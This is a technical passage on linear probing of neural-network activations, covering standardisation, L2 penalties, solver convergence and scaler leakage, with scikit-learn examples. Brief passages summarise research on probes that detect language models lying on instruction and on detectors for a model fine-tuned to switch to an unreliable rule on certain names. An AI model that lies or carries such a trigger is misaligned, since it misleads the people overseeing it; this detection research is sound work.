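The same calculation applies to whole layers. If activations grow tenfold between two layers, a fixed λ on raw activations acts 100 times more weakly at the later one. At a layer whose coordinates all have a standard deviation of 10, the running example's default λ of 1/384 is equivalent to 1/38,400 on standardised weights. Tuning λ separately for each layer can correct for a common scale if the researcher tries a wide enough range of values, but not for unequal scales within a layer, because each layer has only one λ.

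The formula for the weights in the previous section shows what happens within a layer. At the minimum of the loss, the intercept condition makes Σᵢ qᵢyᵢ equal to zero, so the means drop out. A probe trained on raw activations has standardised weights

vⱼ = C sⱼ² Σᵢ qᵢ yᵢ zᵢⱼ

while a probe trained on standardised activations has the same formula without sⱼ². If the penalty is strong enough to keep every qᵢ close to ½, the sum is proportional to the difference between the two class means, and the raw probe multiplies that difference by the coordinate's variance.

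Suppose 100 coordinates have a standard deviation of about 1 and each carries a little information about truth, with means of +0.25 for true statements and −0.25 for false ones. Another coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and carries no information about truth. In 384 training statements, its class means will typically differ by about 10 by chance. Under a strong L2 penalty, this coordinate adds noise of about 1,000 to the raw probe's test scores, compared with a signal of 12.5, and accuracy is close to 50%. After standardisation, the same coordinate adds noise of only 0.1, and accuracy is about 99%.

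Weakening the penalty reduces this problem but may not remove it. If the training data are not linearly separable and the best weights are unique, the predictions of the raw and standardised probes converge as λ approaches zero. If the data are separable, as in the running example, the weights approach the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The width of that gap depends on the units of each coordinate, so the two probes can still differ.

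### How much scale varies

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and activations taken from this sum tend to grow with depth. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner reported in 2023 that the length of the residual-stream vector in GPT-2 XL grew by about 4.5% per layer, or about eightfold over 48 layers. If the standard deviations grow in proportion, a fixed λ acts nearly 70 times more weakly at the end than at the start. But length also depends on the means, so researchers should measure the standard deviations directly.

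Individual coordinates can differ far more in scale. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported that a handful of activations in large language models can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. These "massive activations" occur at a few token positions, such as the first token and, in some models, the first full stop. Their values stay nearly the same whatever the input.

A large value that is the same in every example does little harm to a converged probe, since it adds the same amount to every score and the intercept cancels it. It becomes a problem if it occurs in only some examples. For example, if every statement ends with a full stop, the probe reads the activation there, and the massive value appears only at the first full stop in the text, then a statement containing "Dr." or "U.S." would lack the value at its last token. The coordinate would therefore vary enormously across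 statements for a reason unrelated to truth. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) compared raw and standardised hidden states because of concern about such "rogue dimensions", but it measured the geometry of how language models represent words, not probe accuracy.

Scale also differs between a trained network and the randomly initialised copy that researchers use as a baseline. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) measured this difference in BIOT and CBraMod, two networks trained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. BIOT's features were 3.5 to 11 times larger with random weights than with trained ones. A fixed λ on raw features would therefore penalise the probe on the random network 12 to 121 times more weakly. At CBraMod's output layer, the standard deviation was 0.057 with trained weights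 and 7.32 with random ones, a ratio of 128.

Joining vectors from different sources can produce features with unequal scales. For the language part of their models, Theodoridis and colleagues joined the average activation over all image tokens to the activation at the last token. Averaging usually reduces variance, so without standardisation the L2 penalty would probably favour the half from the last token.

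### Solvers that stop too early

Most solvers start with small or zero weights and improve them step by step. Gradient descent, the simplest, subtracts the gradient of the loss, multiplied by a learning rate η, from the weights. When the activations are centred, the derivative of the log loss with respect to wⱼ is sⱼ times the derivative with respect to vⱼ. Since vⱼ = sⱼwⱼ, a step on raw activations subtracts ηsⱼ² times the derivative with respect to vⱼ from vⱼ. Training on raw activations is therefore equivalent to training on standardised ones with a learning rate of ηsⱼ² for each coordinate j.

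The coordinate with the largest scale limits the learning rate η for all the others. At zero weights, the log loss has a curvature of sⱼ²/4 along coordinate j, where sⱼ is the coordinate's standard deviation, and gradient descent overshoots by more at each step when η exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 therefore limits η to less than 0.0008. Coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 then learn 10,000 times more slowly than that one.

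Stopping gradient descent before the slow coordinates converge acts like an extra L2 penalty. In a quadratic approximation to the loss, with curvature h along a coordinate and learning rate η, t steps from zero cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of the distance to the best weight. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the fraction is h/(h + λ). When both fractions are small, they are approximately equal if λ = 1/(ηt).

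With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 covers 92% of the distance, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 covers only 2.5%. A researcher who trains every layer with the same recipe may therefore penalise layers with small activations much more heavily, even with λ set to zero. Theodoridis and colleagues give a related reason for standardising. They found that coordinate variances differed substantially across layers and suggested, without measuring the effect, that this could make some probes harder to optimise and comparisons between layers less reliable.

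Adam, a variant of gradient descent, divides each derivative by its typical recent size. A raw weight then moves by roughly η per step whatever its coordinate's scale, but vⱼ still moves by about ηsⱼ. Making the activations ten times larger therefore makes learning ten times faster, rather than 100 times faster as in plain gradient descent. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains its probes with Adam for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) at every layer, and records the first layer whose accuracy reaches 60%. Its description of the probes lists no standardisation step. If later layers have larger activations, their probes learn faster, which could affect which layer is recorded. Repeating the analysis with standardised activations would test this.

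Scikit-learn's logistic regression uses the L-BFGS solver by default. L-BFGS estimates curvature from recent gradients, so it handles unequal scales better than gradient descent does, but it still needs enough iterations. By default it stops after 100 iterations, or earlier if the largest component of the gradient falls below 0.0001. *Ulterior Motives* allows 1,000 iterations. If the solver reaches the limit, scikit-learn issues a convergence warning with advice to allow more iterations or scale the data.

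*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, calls standardisation essential because large hidden states would otherwise dominate the L-BFGS step, and accuracy would reflect scale more than decodability. That explanation can only hold for solvers that stop early, because with a positive λ the loss has a single minimum, and every solver that reaches it returns the same probe.

A solver can also stop too early without a warning, because the gradient shrinks with the activations while the tolerance stays fixed. Suppose every coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.001 and a correlation with the label of less than 0.2. At zero weights and with balanced classes, every component of the average gradient is then below 0.0001, so a solver with that tolerance stops at its starting point and reports that it has converged. To guard against this, Johny and Sankoorikal required every gradient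 component in their logistic regressions to fall below 0.00001 and refitted each selected model with a stricter tolerance.

In computer vision, researchers often standardise activations by placing a batch-normalisation layer before the probe. The layer uses each batch's mean and standard deviation during training, and running averages of them at test time. Kaiming He and colleagues used this layer, without its usual learned scale and shift, to probe masked autoencoders, which are networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images. They noted that the classifier remains linear and that the layer let them use one learning rate for features of different magnitudes.

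### What the measured comparisons show

Johny and Sankoorikal provide the clearest measurements of the solver effect, although not on a language model. They were checking a claim that brief extra training on unlabelled EEG greatly improves seizure detection. The table shows AUROC, multiplied by 100, for linear probes on BIOT's frozen features. The raw and standardised probes in the first two rows used the same ten-epoch training recipe.

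| Probe | Trained BIOT | Randomly initialised BIOT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features, fixed recipe | 55.0 | 90.1 |
| Standardised features, fixed recipe | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Standardised features, L2 logistic regression | 84.0 | 89.1 |

Standardising raised the trained network's score by 24 points and slightly lowered the random network's. The random network appeared to be 35 points ahead with raw features, but only 5 points ahead with logistic regression. The test set contains just two patients, so neither gap is much evidence of which network is better in general. But all three rows use the same patients and features, so the changes down each column come from the probe.

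On Siena, a second EEG dataset, the main obstacle was the fixed training recipe rather than the raw features. That recipe scored 51.3 on raw features and 68.6 on standardised ones. When Johny and Sankoorikal tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay on the raw features and allowed up to 500 epochs, the raw-feature score rose to 73.6. Most of the apparent benefit of the extra EEG training was false. It was 9.2 points with the fixed recipe on raw features, but only 1.7 points when they either tuned the probe on raw features or kept the fixed recipe and standardised the features.

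However, standardising did not overturn most of the study's results. Of 26 comparisons between versions of the networks, 23 led to the same classification with raw and standardised features under the fixed recipe. The other three involved BIOT on Siena.

The closest result on language models comes from Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and tried to identify the correct answer from their activations, even when the models were instructed to give a wrong one. The method takes the average difference between the activations of correct and incorrect options as a direction, projects the activations for each option of a new question onto it, and picks the option with the highest projection. On Gemma-3, which has a few very large activation dimensions, accuracy was 0.389 with raw activations and 0.735 with standardised ones,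 compared with 0.25 for guessing.

This is a difference of class means, not a fitted logistic probe. As shown above, a logistic probe behaves like a difference of means only when the penalty is very strong, so 35 points probably overstates the effect on a typical probe. Dingeto also trained a logistic probe on the standardised activations and found similar results, but does not report one on raw activations.

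Dingeto's raw results on Gemma-3 also show how to recognise a scaling failure. In a more cautious analysis, accuracy was 0.420 when the model was concealing its answers, but only 0.340 in a control where it answered honestly. In comparable controls on other models, the method reached 0.751 and 0.881. A probe that fails even where the answer should be easy to read probably has a technical fault, so its low score should not count as evidence that the model lacks the information.

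Raw activations do not cause such a collapse in every model. Gao and colleagues tested a mean-difference classifier on raw activations from six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. At the best layer, it averaged 82.7% over models and datasets, against 83.6% for a standardised logistic probe with an untuned penalty. Averaged over all layers, it trailed by 3.6 points. The two classifiers differ in both scaling and fitting method, so these gaps do not measure the effect of either alone.

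*What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) contains the largest systematic comparison of probes trained with and without standardisation. Standardisation raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, from 65.9% to 68.8% (the rounded figures differ by 2.9), and helped at 89.2% of layers. The average gain ranged from 0.8 points for one family of image networks to 4.2 for another. In ResNet, the gain was 1.8 points in early layers, 5.1 in middle layers and 2.9 in late layers, so leaving out standardisation would also have changed the comparison between layers.

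Heo and colleagues, however, used a network's weights, not its activations, to predict which classes of image it had been trained on. Their classifier is non-linear and combines four sets of measurements whose scales differ by construction. They also standardised each example separately, subtracting the mean of its values and dividing by their standard deviation. Unlike the formula at the start of this section, that operation can destroy linear separability. For example, it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), so no classifier could tell them apart afterwards.

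A direct test on language models would be to fit the same logistic probe to raw and standardised activations at every layer, using the same splits and tuning λ separately for each version. No published study seems to have done this. For the running example, it would take only 64 sets of fits, two for each of the 32 layers.

### When standardising lowers accuracy

Standardising can lower a probe's accuracy when the informative coordinates have more variance than the noise, because it gives every coordinate the same variance. Suppose 16 of the 4,096 coordinates carry information about truth, each with class means a quarter of a standard deviation above and below zero. The other 4,080 are independent noise with a tenth of that standard deviation. With 384 training statements and a very strong L2 penalty, a probe on raw activations classifies about 84% of new statements correctly. After standardisation,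 the noise coordinates have as much influence as the informative ones, and accuracy falls to about 62%.

Rounding can produce noise of this kind. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* stores activations as 16-bit numbers, a common way to save space. The usual 16-bit format rounds values between 1,024 and 2,048 to whole numbers, so if a coordinate varies by 0.5 around 2,000, its stored variation would be largely rounding error. Standardising would scale that error up to match the variation in other coordinates. Converting the numbers to 32 bits afterwards does not recover the lost precision.

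Standardisation can also give too much weight to coordinates that are nearly constant in training. If a coordinate's training standard deviation is 0.001 and a test activation is 1 above the training mean, its standardised value is 1,000, which may decide the classification on its own. Researchers can prevent this by setting a lower limit for sⱼ or dropping such coordinates.

The effect of standardisation also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the activations affects a standardised probe but not a converged L2 probe on raw activations, because the raw probe's weights rotate with the activations and keep their length. For example, take two independent quantities with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. If each has its own coordinate, standardising gives them equal standard deviations. If the coordinates are their sum and difference, each divided by √2, both coordinates have a standard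 deviation of about 7.1. Standardising then divides both by the same number, so one quantity still varies 100 times as much as the other.

### Centring, a single scale factor and whitening

Centring subtracts each feature's mean without changing its scale. It does not change the predictions if the intercept is not penalised and the solver converges. However, it can help the solver converge, and it can change the predictions in software that penalises the intercept, such as scikit-learn's "liblinear" solver.

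Dividing all centred activations at a layer by one number, such as the square root of their average variance, removes differences in overall scale between layers. It keeps the relative variances of the coordinates and does not depend on the choice of axes, but it handles outlier coordinates poorly. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have 1, the average variance is 3.4. Dividing by its square root leaves the outlier's standard deviation 100 times larger than the others and makes the L2 penalty on the other coordinates' weights 3.4 times stronger.

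Whitening rescales the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction, not just along each coordinate, and no two coordinates are correlated. This solves the problem of the rotated axes but requires estimating the correlation between every pair of coordinates. With 384 training statements, the centred activations span at most 383 dimensions, so at least 3,713 of the 4,096 dimensions have no variance to rescale.

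Whitening within those 383 dimensions gives every training activation an inner product of 383 with itself and −1 with every other. With balanced classes, the solution then gives every training statement the same q, so the weights point in the same direction for every λ. Tuning the penalty no longer changes the accuracy, and the researcher loses the main defence against overfitting. Whitening is more practical when there are far more examples than coordinates, or after reducing the activations to a few dozen dimensions.

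| Transformation | Equalises layers | Equalises coordinates | Depends on the axes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | No | No | No | Leaves all differences in scale |
| One scale factor per layer | Yes | No | No | Outliers still dominate |
| Standardisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Enlarges low-variance noise |
| Whitening | Yes | Yes | No | Needs many examples |

Standardisation is a sensible default because the same training settings then suit many layers and a single extreme coordinate cannot dominate the probe. There is less reason to standardise when the solver converges, λ is tuned over a wide range and no coordinate is extreme. Scaling all coordinates by a single factor may then work as well or better, which can be checked on the validation set.

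### Converting the weights back to raw coordinates

A standardised probe with weights vⱼ and intercept c corresponds to a raw probe with

wⱼ = vⱼ/sⱼ and b = c − Σⱼ vⱼμⱼ/sⱼ

Suppose two coordinates have means of 50 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, and the standardised probe has weights (1, 1) and an intercept of 0. The equivalent probe on raw activations has weights (0.1, 2) and an intercept of −5.2. The activation (60, 0.6) becomes (1, 1) after standardisation and scores 2. Its score under the raw probe is 6 + 1.2 − 5.2, which is also 2. Comparing the two probes' scores on a few real activations can quickly catch mistakes in the conversion.

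Researchers need the raw weights to change a network's behaviour by adding the probe's direction to its activations. Gao and colleagues convert their weights in this way and then scale the resulting vector to length 1. The intercept doesn't affect the direction, but researchers still need it to classify raw activations with the probe.

Probe directions also need to be compared in the same coordinates. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles in standardised coordinates. If the two features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, these vectors become (0.1, 10) and (0.1, −10) in raw coordinates, which point in almost exactly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues compared how much each method's direction changed when they dropped 20% of the training and validation examples, but they used standardised coordinates for xRFM and raw coordinates for the other methods. This could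 explain part of the difference they found between xRFM and the other methods.

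## Fitting the scaler on training data only

The means and standard deviations in a scaler are estimated from data, like the probe's weights. The researcher should therefore compute them on the training examples alone and apply them unchanged to the validation and test examples. In cross-validation, each fold needs its own scaler, computed from that fold's training examples. If the researcher standardises all 600 statements before making the folds, each fold's training data already depend on its test data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that making the folds afterwards cannot remove the test information.

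A researcher who later refits the probe on the combined training and validation sets, as Gao and colleagues do, should also recompute the scaler on those 480 statements.

In scikit-learn, the usual mistake looks like this:

```python
X = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)   # uses all 600 statements
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(
    X, y, test_size=120, stratify=y)
probe = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
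```

The correct version splits first and puts the scaler and the classifier into one object:

```python
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(
    X, y, test_size=120, stratify=y)
probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression())
probe.fit(X_train, y_train)             # uses 480 statements
probe.score(X_test, y_test)             # reuses the stored scaler
```

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* recommends this pipeline because it makes the mistake hard to commit. Fitting the pipeline fits both parts on the same examples, and predicting only applies the stored scaler. Calling `cross_val_score(probe, X, y, cv=5)` on the unscaled activations refits both parts in every fold. For related statements, `cv` should be a grouped splitter.

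Some probing studies apply the rule strictly. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which predicts from a language model's activations whether its answer will be true, fits a separate scaler and probe on each random resample of the training fold. It also uses only training data to choose which part of each layer to read.

### How much a scaler fitted on all examples can matter

Suppose the researcher fits the scaler on all N = 600 statements instead of the n = 480 outside the test set. For a coordinate with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two means has variance

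σ²(1/n − 1/N)

which gives a typical shift of 0.02σ. The standard deviation changes by a typical fraction of

√[ (κ − 1)/4 × (1/n − 1/N) ]

where κ is the coordinate's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. A normal distribution has κ = 3, so the typical change is 1.4%.

As with centring, an unpenalised intercept cancels the shift in the means once the solver has converged. Only the changes in scale affect the probe, through the L2 penalty. A 1.4% change in a coordinate's standard deviation changes the penalty on its weight by about 2.9%.

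Under a very strong penalty, each coordinate's contribution to the score also changes by about 2.9%. If the coordinates are roughly independent, these changes partly cancel, and a statement's score moves by about 3% of the within-class standard deviation of scores. For a probe with 90% accuracy and normally distributed scores, about 0.4% of statements would cross the threshold, or half a statement out of 120. A statement that crosses is about as likely to become right as wrong. Most of the movement in a statement's score comes from the other statements in the scaler, since each statement supplies only 1/600 of the data behind each variance.

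The liblinear solver is an exception to the argument about means because it penalises the intercept, but the effect is tiny. If the shifts are independent across coordinates, cancelling them requires an intercept of about 0.02‖v‖, where v is the vector of standardised weights. This adds about 0.04% to the penalty if the intercept was previously near zero.

Including the test set changes the fitted scaler more when the sample is small or the features have heavy tails. With 40 of 50 examples outside the test set, the means typically shift by 0.07 standard deviations and the standard deviations by 5%. With the original 480 of 600 examples outside the test set but a kurtosis of 30, the standard deviations change by about 5.5%.

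A single extreme test activation can have a much larger effect. In the earlier example of a nearly constant coordinate, a scaler fitted on the training set gave one test activation a value of 1,000. Including that statement when fitting the scaler raises the standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.041 and lowers the value to 24.5. None of the N examples used to fit a scaler can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is 24.5 for N = 600. This limit does not apply to new statements, so the shared scaler hides a weakness that would appear in later use.

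### Theory and measurements of scaler leakage

Moscovich and Rosset (2019) show in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that validation error can be biased when validation examples help to determine a transformation, even one that uses no labels, because their transformed values no longer have the same distribution as those of new examples. Preprocessing the whole dataset before cross-validation is common. Of the 20 papers with cross-validated predictions that they found in a year and a half of *Science*, seven did this, two of them by standardising.

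In one of their examples, they rescale features before fitting a lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute sizes of the weights. A validation example with an unusually large value on some feature raises that feature's estimated scale. Dividing by the larger scale makes the penalty shrink the feature's weight more, and this extra shrinkage increases the error most on that same validation example. The validation error therefore overstates the error on new examples.

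Moscovich and Rosset proved this for a simplified lasso without noise and found a bias in the same direction when they simulated the full lasso with five features. With 10,000 features, validation error was no longer always higher. The bias disappears as the number of examples grows, but only if the number of features stays fixed. A linear probe usually has more coordinates than examples, so we can't conclude from this result that its bias is small. In another of their examples, which keeps only the highest-variance features before a linear regression, the bias grows without limit as features are added while the number of examples stays fixed.

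Measurements on tabular data have found almost no effect from leakage through the scaler. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared leaked and correct pipelines on the same splits of eight datasets. Fitting the scaler on all the data changed AUROC by an average of −0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03). This average includes random forests, which are insensitive to scale, but it would still be close to zero without them. The largest change on any dataset was −0.17 points, on a synthetic dataset with 250 examples.

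Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran the comparison on 2,047 datasets and found an average change of 0.000 in AUROC for logistic regression. On smaller samples of the larger datasets, including test data when fitting the scaler raised AUROC by 0.005 with 50 examples, 0.002 with 200 and at most 0.001 with 500 or more. This agrees with the estimate above that the scaler changes more when there are fewer examples.

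Neither study covers the typical probing situation. Sharma's widest dataset had 150 features and 800 examples, and Roth's median dataset had 18 features and about 1,900 examples. Roth describes the bias as proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 480 statements, that ratio is about 900 times larger than in Roth's median dataset, so we can't assume the near-zero averages hold for probes. The calculation for the running example is better evidence for probes, but it assumes a strong penalty and roughly independent coordinates. If the raw activations still exist, a researcher who inherits standardised ones can check the effect by fitting the probe on the same split with the scaler fitted to all the data and then to the training data only.

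### Choosing features by their labels

Standardising uses no labels, so fitting the scaler on all the data cannot favour features that happen to match the test labels, as feature selection can. The scikit-learn documentation has an example with 200 examples, 10,000 random features and random labels. Selecting the 25 features most associated with the labels before splitting gives a test accuracy of 0.76. Selecting them on the training set alone gives 0.5, the correct result for data with no signal.

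The same thing would happen in the running example. Suppose the labels of the 600 statements are coin tosses, and the researcher uses all 600 to select the 25 of 4,096 coordinates that correlate most strongly with the labels. If the coordinates are independent, the selected ones have an average correlation of about 0.12 with the labels by chance. Because the selection included the test statements, these correlations hold in the test set too. A classifier that adds up the 25 coordinates, with signs learned from the training set, would score about 73% on the test set.

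Sharma added at least 150 noise features to each dataset and found that selecting features before the split raised AUROC by 1.93 points on average. Roth found an average increase of 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten examples, and a negligible effect at more typical dimensions. Probing is well within the high-dimensional range where this mistake matters. A researcher who wants to probe only the "most truth-related" coordinates, neurons or attention heads has to select them again within every training fold.

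### When test-set statistics change the result

The small estimates above apply when one scaler is fitted on all the data and the training and test examples come from the same population. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) notes that leakage from normalisation can look negligible when the training statistics resemble those of the whole dataset, and shows that a difference appears as the test data shift away from the training data.

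For a logistic probe, this happens through the scales. Suppose a coordinate's mean is five training standard deviations higher in the 120 test statements than in the other 480. The variance over all 600 is then five times the variance within either part, so the penalty on that coordinate's weight becomes five times stronger. In effect, the shared scaler gives the fitting procedure information about which coordinates will be unreliable at test time. This information would not be available when fitting a probe for data that do not exist yet.

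Fitting a second scaler on the test set is a different mistake, usually made by calling `fit_transform` on it instead of `transform`. The training and test activations then have different means subtracted, so the intercept no longer cancels the shift. The effect is small if the two sets have the same class proportions, but if the proportions differ, subtracting the test mean removes part of the signal.

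Suppose a probe trained on balanced data classifies 90% of each class correctly, with normally distributed scores, and 80% of the test statements are true. The test mean then lies closer to the true statements. Centring the test activations on this mean lowers every score, so accuracy on true statements falls to 70% while accuracy on false ones rises to 98%. Overall accuracy drops from 90% to 75%, below the 80% achieved by always answering "true". If every test statement is true, accuracy falls to about 50%. With a single test statement, the centred activation is zero regardless of the statement.

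Class proportions can differ far more than this. EleutherAI described a set of science questions in which over 95% of the easy training examples were labelled "true" and over 95% of the hard test examples were labelled "false". With separate centring, most false test statements would land roughly where true statements had been in training. A probe that has its threshold midway between the classes and scores 90% with the correct scaler would then score about 20%.

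In the report, EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors on a language model it had fine-tuned to answer accurately when a prompt contained one kind of name and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. The group trained the detectors on easy examples of the accurate behaviour, then tested whether they could detect the other behaviour on hard examples with new names. The best average AUROC was 0.87 for methods that didn't use test-set statistics and 0.94 for methods that did. On some datasets the two figures were above 0.95 and above 0.999.

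These gains don't measure the effect of scaling, because the two settings used different scoring methods. The best method with test-set access looked for directions in which the test activations varied unusually compared with the trusted ones, which can reveal the anomaly itself. Still, the results show that unlabelled test activations can be very informative when the test data differ from the training data, so two detectors are hard to compare if only one had access to those activations.

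### Re-centring a probe on a new dataset

Activations from a new dataset may be offset from the training activations because the prompts have a different format or the statements cover a different topic. Subtracting the new dataset's own mean can correct the offset. This is legitimate, but it tests whether the probe works given a batch of unlabelled statements from the new source, with class proportions similar to those in training, whereas keeping the probe and scaler frozen tests whether the probe works on a new statement as it arrives.

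To test the second claim fairly, the researcher can compute the new means on one set of unlabelled statements and measure accuracy on another. It also helps to report the frozen result. An auditor with a complete, fixed collection of transcripts might instead normalise each model's activations over the whole collection, so that probes on different models work at the same scale. This is reasonable if the conclusions concern only that collection, but the resulting accuracy does not describe transcripts collected later.

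AUROC shows whether re-centring is likely to help. Re-centring adds the same constant to all of a linear probe's scores, which can change accuracy but not the ranking of the statements. High AUROC with poor accuracy on a new dataset therefore suggests an offset, while low AUROC means that the probe's direction separates the new classes badly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural-network probes to detect lies that language models told on instruction. With the most data and the fullest access to the models, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie, but 0.67 on other kinds without refitting. Re-centring could not repair the same drop in a linear probe.

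### Saving the scaler with the probe

A probe's weights on standardised activations are of little use without the scaler's means and standard deviations. The two-coordinate probe from the previous section has weights (1, 1) on standardised activations. The scaler converts the activation (45, 0.1) to (−0.5, 0), which scores −0.5, so the probe classifies the statement as false. Without the scaler, the same activation scores 45.1 and the probe classifies the statement as true.

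A model trained on scaled data can perform badly if the scaler is not applied to the test data. In a regression example from scikit-learn, the mean squared error on the test set is 0.90 with the scaler and 62.80 without it. A probe tested on unscaled data often assigns nearly every statement to one class. On balanced data, this gives an accuracy close to 50%, so the layer appears not to represent the property.

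Saving the whole pipeline avoids this, as does converting the weights to raw coordinates before saving them. In cross-validation, each fold's probe has to be used with the scaler from the same fold. A researcher who refits the final probe on 480 statements should save the scaler from that fit, not the earlier one fitted on 384.

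## Choosing the strength of the L2 penalty

After standardising the activations, the researcher has to choose λ, the strength of the L2 penalty. Keeping scikit-learn's default means choosing C = 1, which is a weak penalty for a probe with thousands of weights.

### Why an unpenalised probe has no finite solution

The smallest useful training set has one true statement with an activation of +1 and one false statement with an activation of −1. By symmetry the intercept is zero, so the average log loss is log(1 + exp(−w)). This loss keeps falling towards zero as the weight w grows but never reaches it, so no finite w minimises it. The same happens with 4,096 coordinates whenever the training set is linearly separable, which it almost always is when there are fewer statements than coordinates.

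Adding the penalty (λ/2)w² creates a minimum at the point where

λw = 1/(1 + exp(w))

The solution is w = 0.4 for λ = 1, 4.4 for λ = 1/384, 6.4 for λ = 1/3,840 and 11.4 for λ = 1/1,000,000. Weakening the penalty always makes the weight larger, but over most of this range each tenfold reduction in λ adds only about 2 to w.

If the researcher turns the penalty off, the solver still returns a probe, with whatever weights it had reached when it stopped. Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when gradient descent runs on separable data, the length of w grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction slowly approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Two researchers with the same activations can therefore get different unpenalised probes just because one allowed more iterations.

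### What the penalty does to the direction of the weights

Multiplying w and b by ten makes a probe more confident but does not change any of its classifications. The penalty therefore affects accuracy mainly by changing the direction of w, which the formula from the section on splitting helps to explain:

w = C Σᵢ qᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability that the fitted probe gives to the wrong label for training statement i. A very strong penalty makes all statements count equally, so with balanced classes w points along the difference between the class means. With a weak penalty, the probe has to classify every training statement correctly. Harder statements keep a larger qᵢ and have more influence on w. Some of these are informative borderline cases, but others are mislabelled.

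Gao and colleagues analyse this trade-off for an idealised dataset. Its n activations have p independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the labels depend on the activations through a single true direction. They split the fitted weights into a signal component of length α, along the true direction, and a noise component of length σ, at right angles to it. As n and p grow with n/p fixed, test accuracy approaches

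E[ s(κZ) Φ(αZ/σ) + s(−κZ) (1 − Φ(αZ/σ)) ]

where Z is the position of a new example along the true direction, with a standard normal distribution, and E is the average over Z. The function s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) gives the probability of a true label, κ sets how closely the labels follow the true direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first product is the probability that the label is true and the probe agrees, and the second is the same for false labels.

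This formula depends on the fitted weights only through the ratio α/σ. If the labels follow the true direction without error, it simplifies to ½ + arctan(α/σ)/π, which is 75% when the signal and noise components are equally long and 90% when the signal is three times as long. With κ = 2, equal lengths give 68% and a perfect direction gives 78%, because the labels are partly random. The penalty shrinks both components, and it raises accuracy as long as the noise shrinks proportionally more. Past some point the signal shrinks proportionally more, and accuracy falls again.

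The theory helps explain this pattern but is not useful for predicting a real probe's accuracy. With 384 statements and 4,096 independent coordinates, a probe using the difference of class means would have α/σ of about 0.24 and reach only 58% accuracy, even with perfect labels. Real probes often do far better, probably because activations are highly correlated and a property such as truth affects many coordinates at once.

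Gao and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on real activations depends on n/p. They varied n in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and the median correlation between the accuracies predicted from the theory and the measured ones was 0.90. This is weaker support than it seems, because they chose the penalty that gave the best agreement in each combination. They also kept p fixed within each combination, so the test could not distinguish an effect of n/p from an effect of n alone.

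### Label errors and correlated noise

Label errors are one reason a weak penalty can reduce accuracy. Suppose the mean activations of true and false statements in the running example each lie 3.3 from their midpoint, and every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If all training labels are correct, a very strong and a very weak penalty both give about 99% accuracy on new statements. If a random 20% of the training labels are wrong, the strong penalty gives about 95% and the weak one 86%.

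The weakly penalised probe also has to fit the wrong labels, and each mislabelled statement has nearly twice the influence of a correctly labelled one. This lowers α/σ from 0.60 to 0.35. If the test labels contained the same share of errors, the researcher would measure accuracies of about 77% and 72%.

A very strong penalty has a different weakness because it prevents the probe from accounting for correlations between coordinates. Suppose one coordinate contains information about truth plus a large disturbance, and another contains only the same disturbance. A good probe subtracts the second from the first. But the class means differ only in the first coordinate, so a very strong penalty gives the second almost no weight and leaves the disturbance in the score.

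Strong penalties can also cause problems when the classes are unbalanced. If 60% of the training statements are true, the intercept is about log(60/40), or 0.41. Once the penalty shrinks the weights so much that they never change the score by more than this, the probe classifies every statement as true, although its AUROC may still be high.

The ratio of signal to noise also determines whether two training sets give similar directions, which matters to researchers who want to add a probe's direction to a network's activations. Gao and colleagues derive an approximate cosine similarity of α²/(α² + σ²) for two probes trained on separate samples. They measured stability by repeatedly dropping 20% of the examples and refitting. The median similarity over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with λ = 1/n. Probes trained on separate data would agree less,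 because any two of these refits share about 80% of their examples. With that much overlap, even a difference of class means that consisted entirely of sampling noise would have a similarity of about 0.8 between refits.

### What C = 1 means for a wide probe

At a fixed C, λ falls as the training set grows. With C = 1, λ is 1/384 for the running example's 384 training statements and 1/3,840 for ten times as many.

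This dependence on sample size is often reasonable. Minimising the penalised loss is the same as finding the most probable weights under the prior assumption that each weight is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance C. If C is fixed, this prior stays the same as the dataset grows, so the data should count for more. If λ were fixed instead, the prior's variance would shrink with every added statement.

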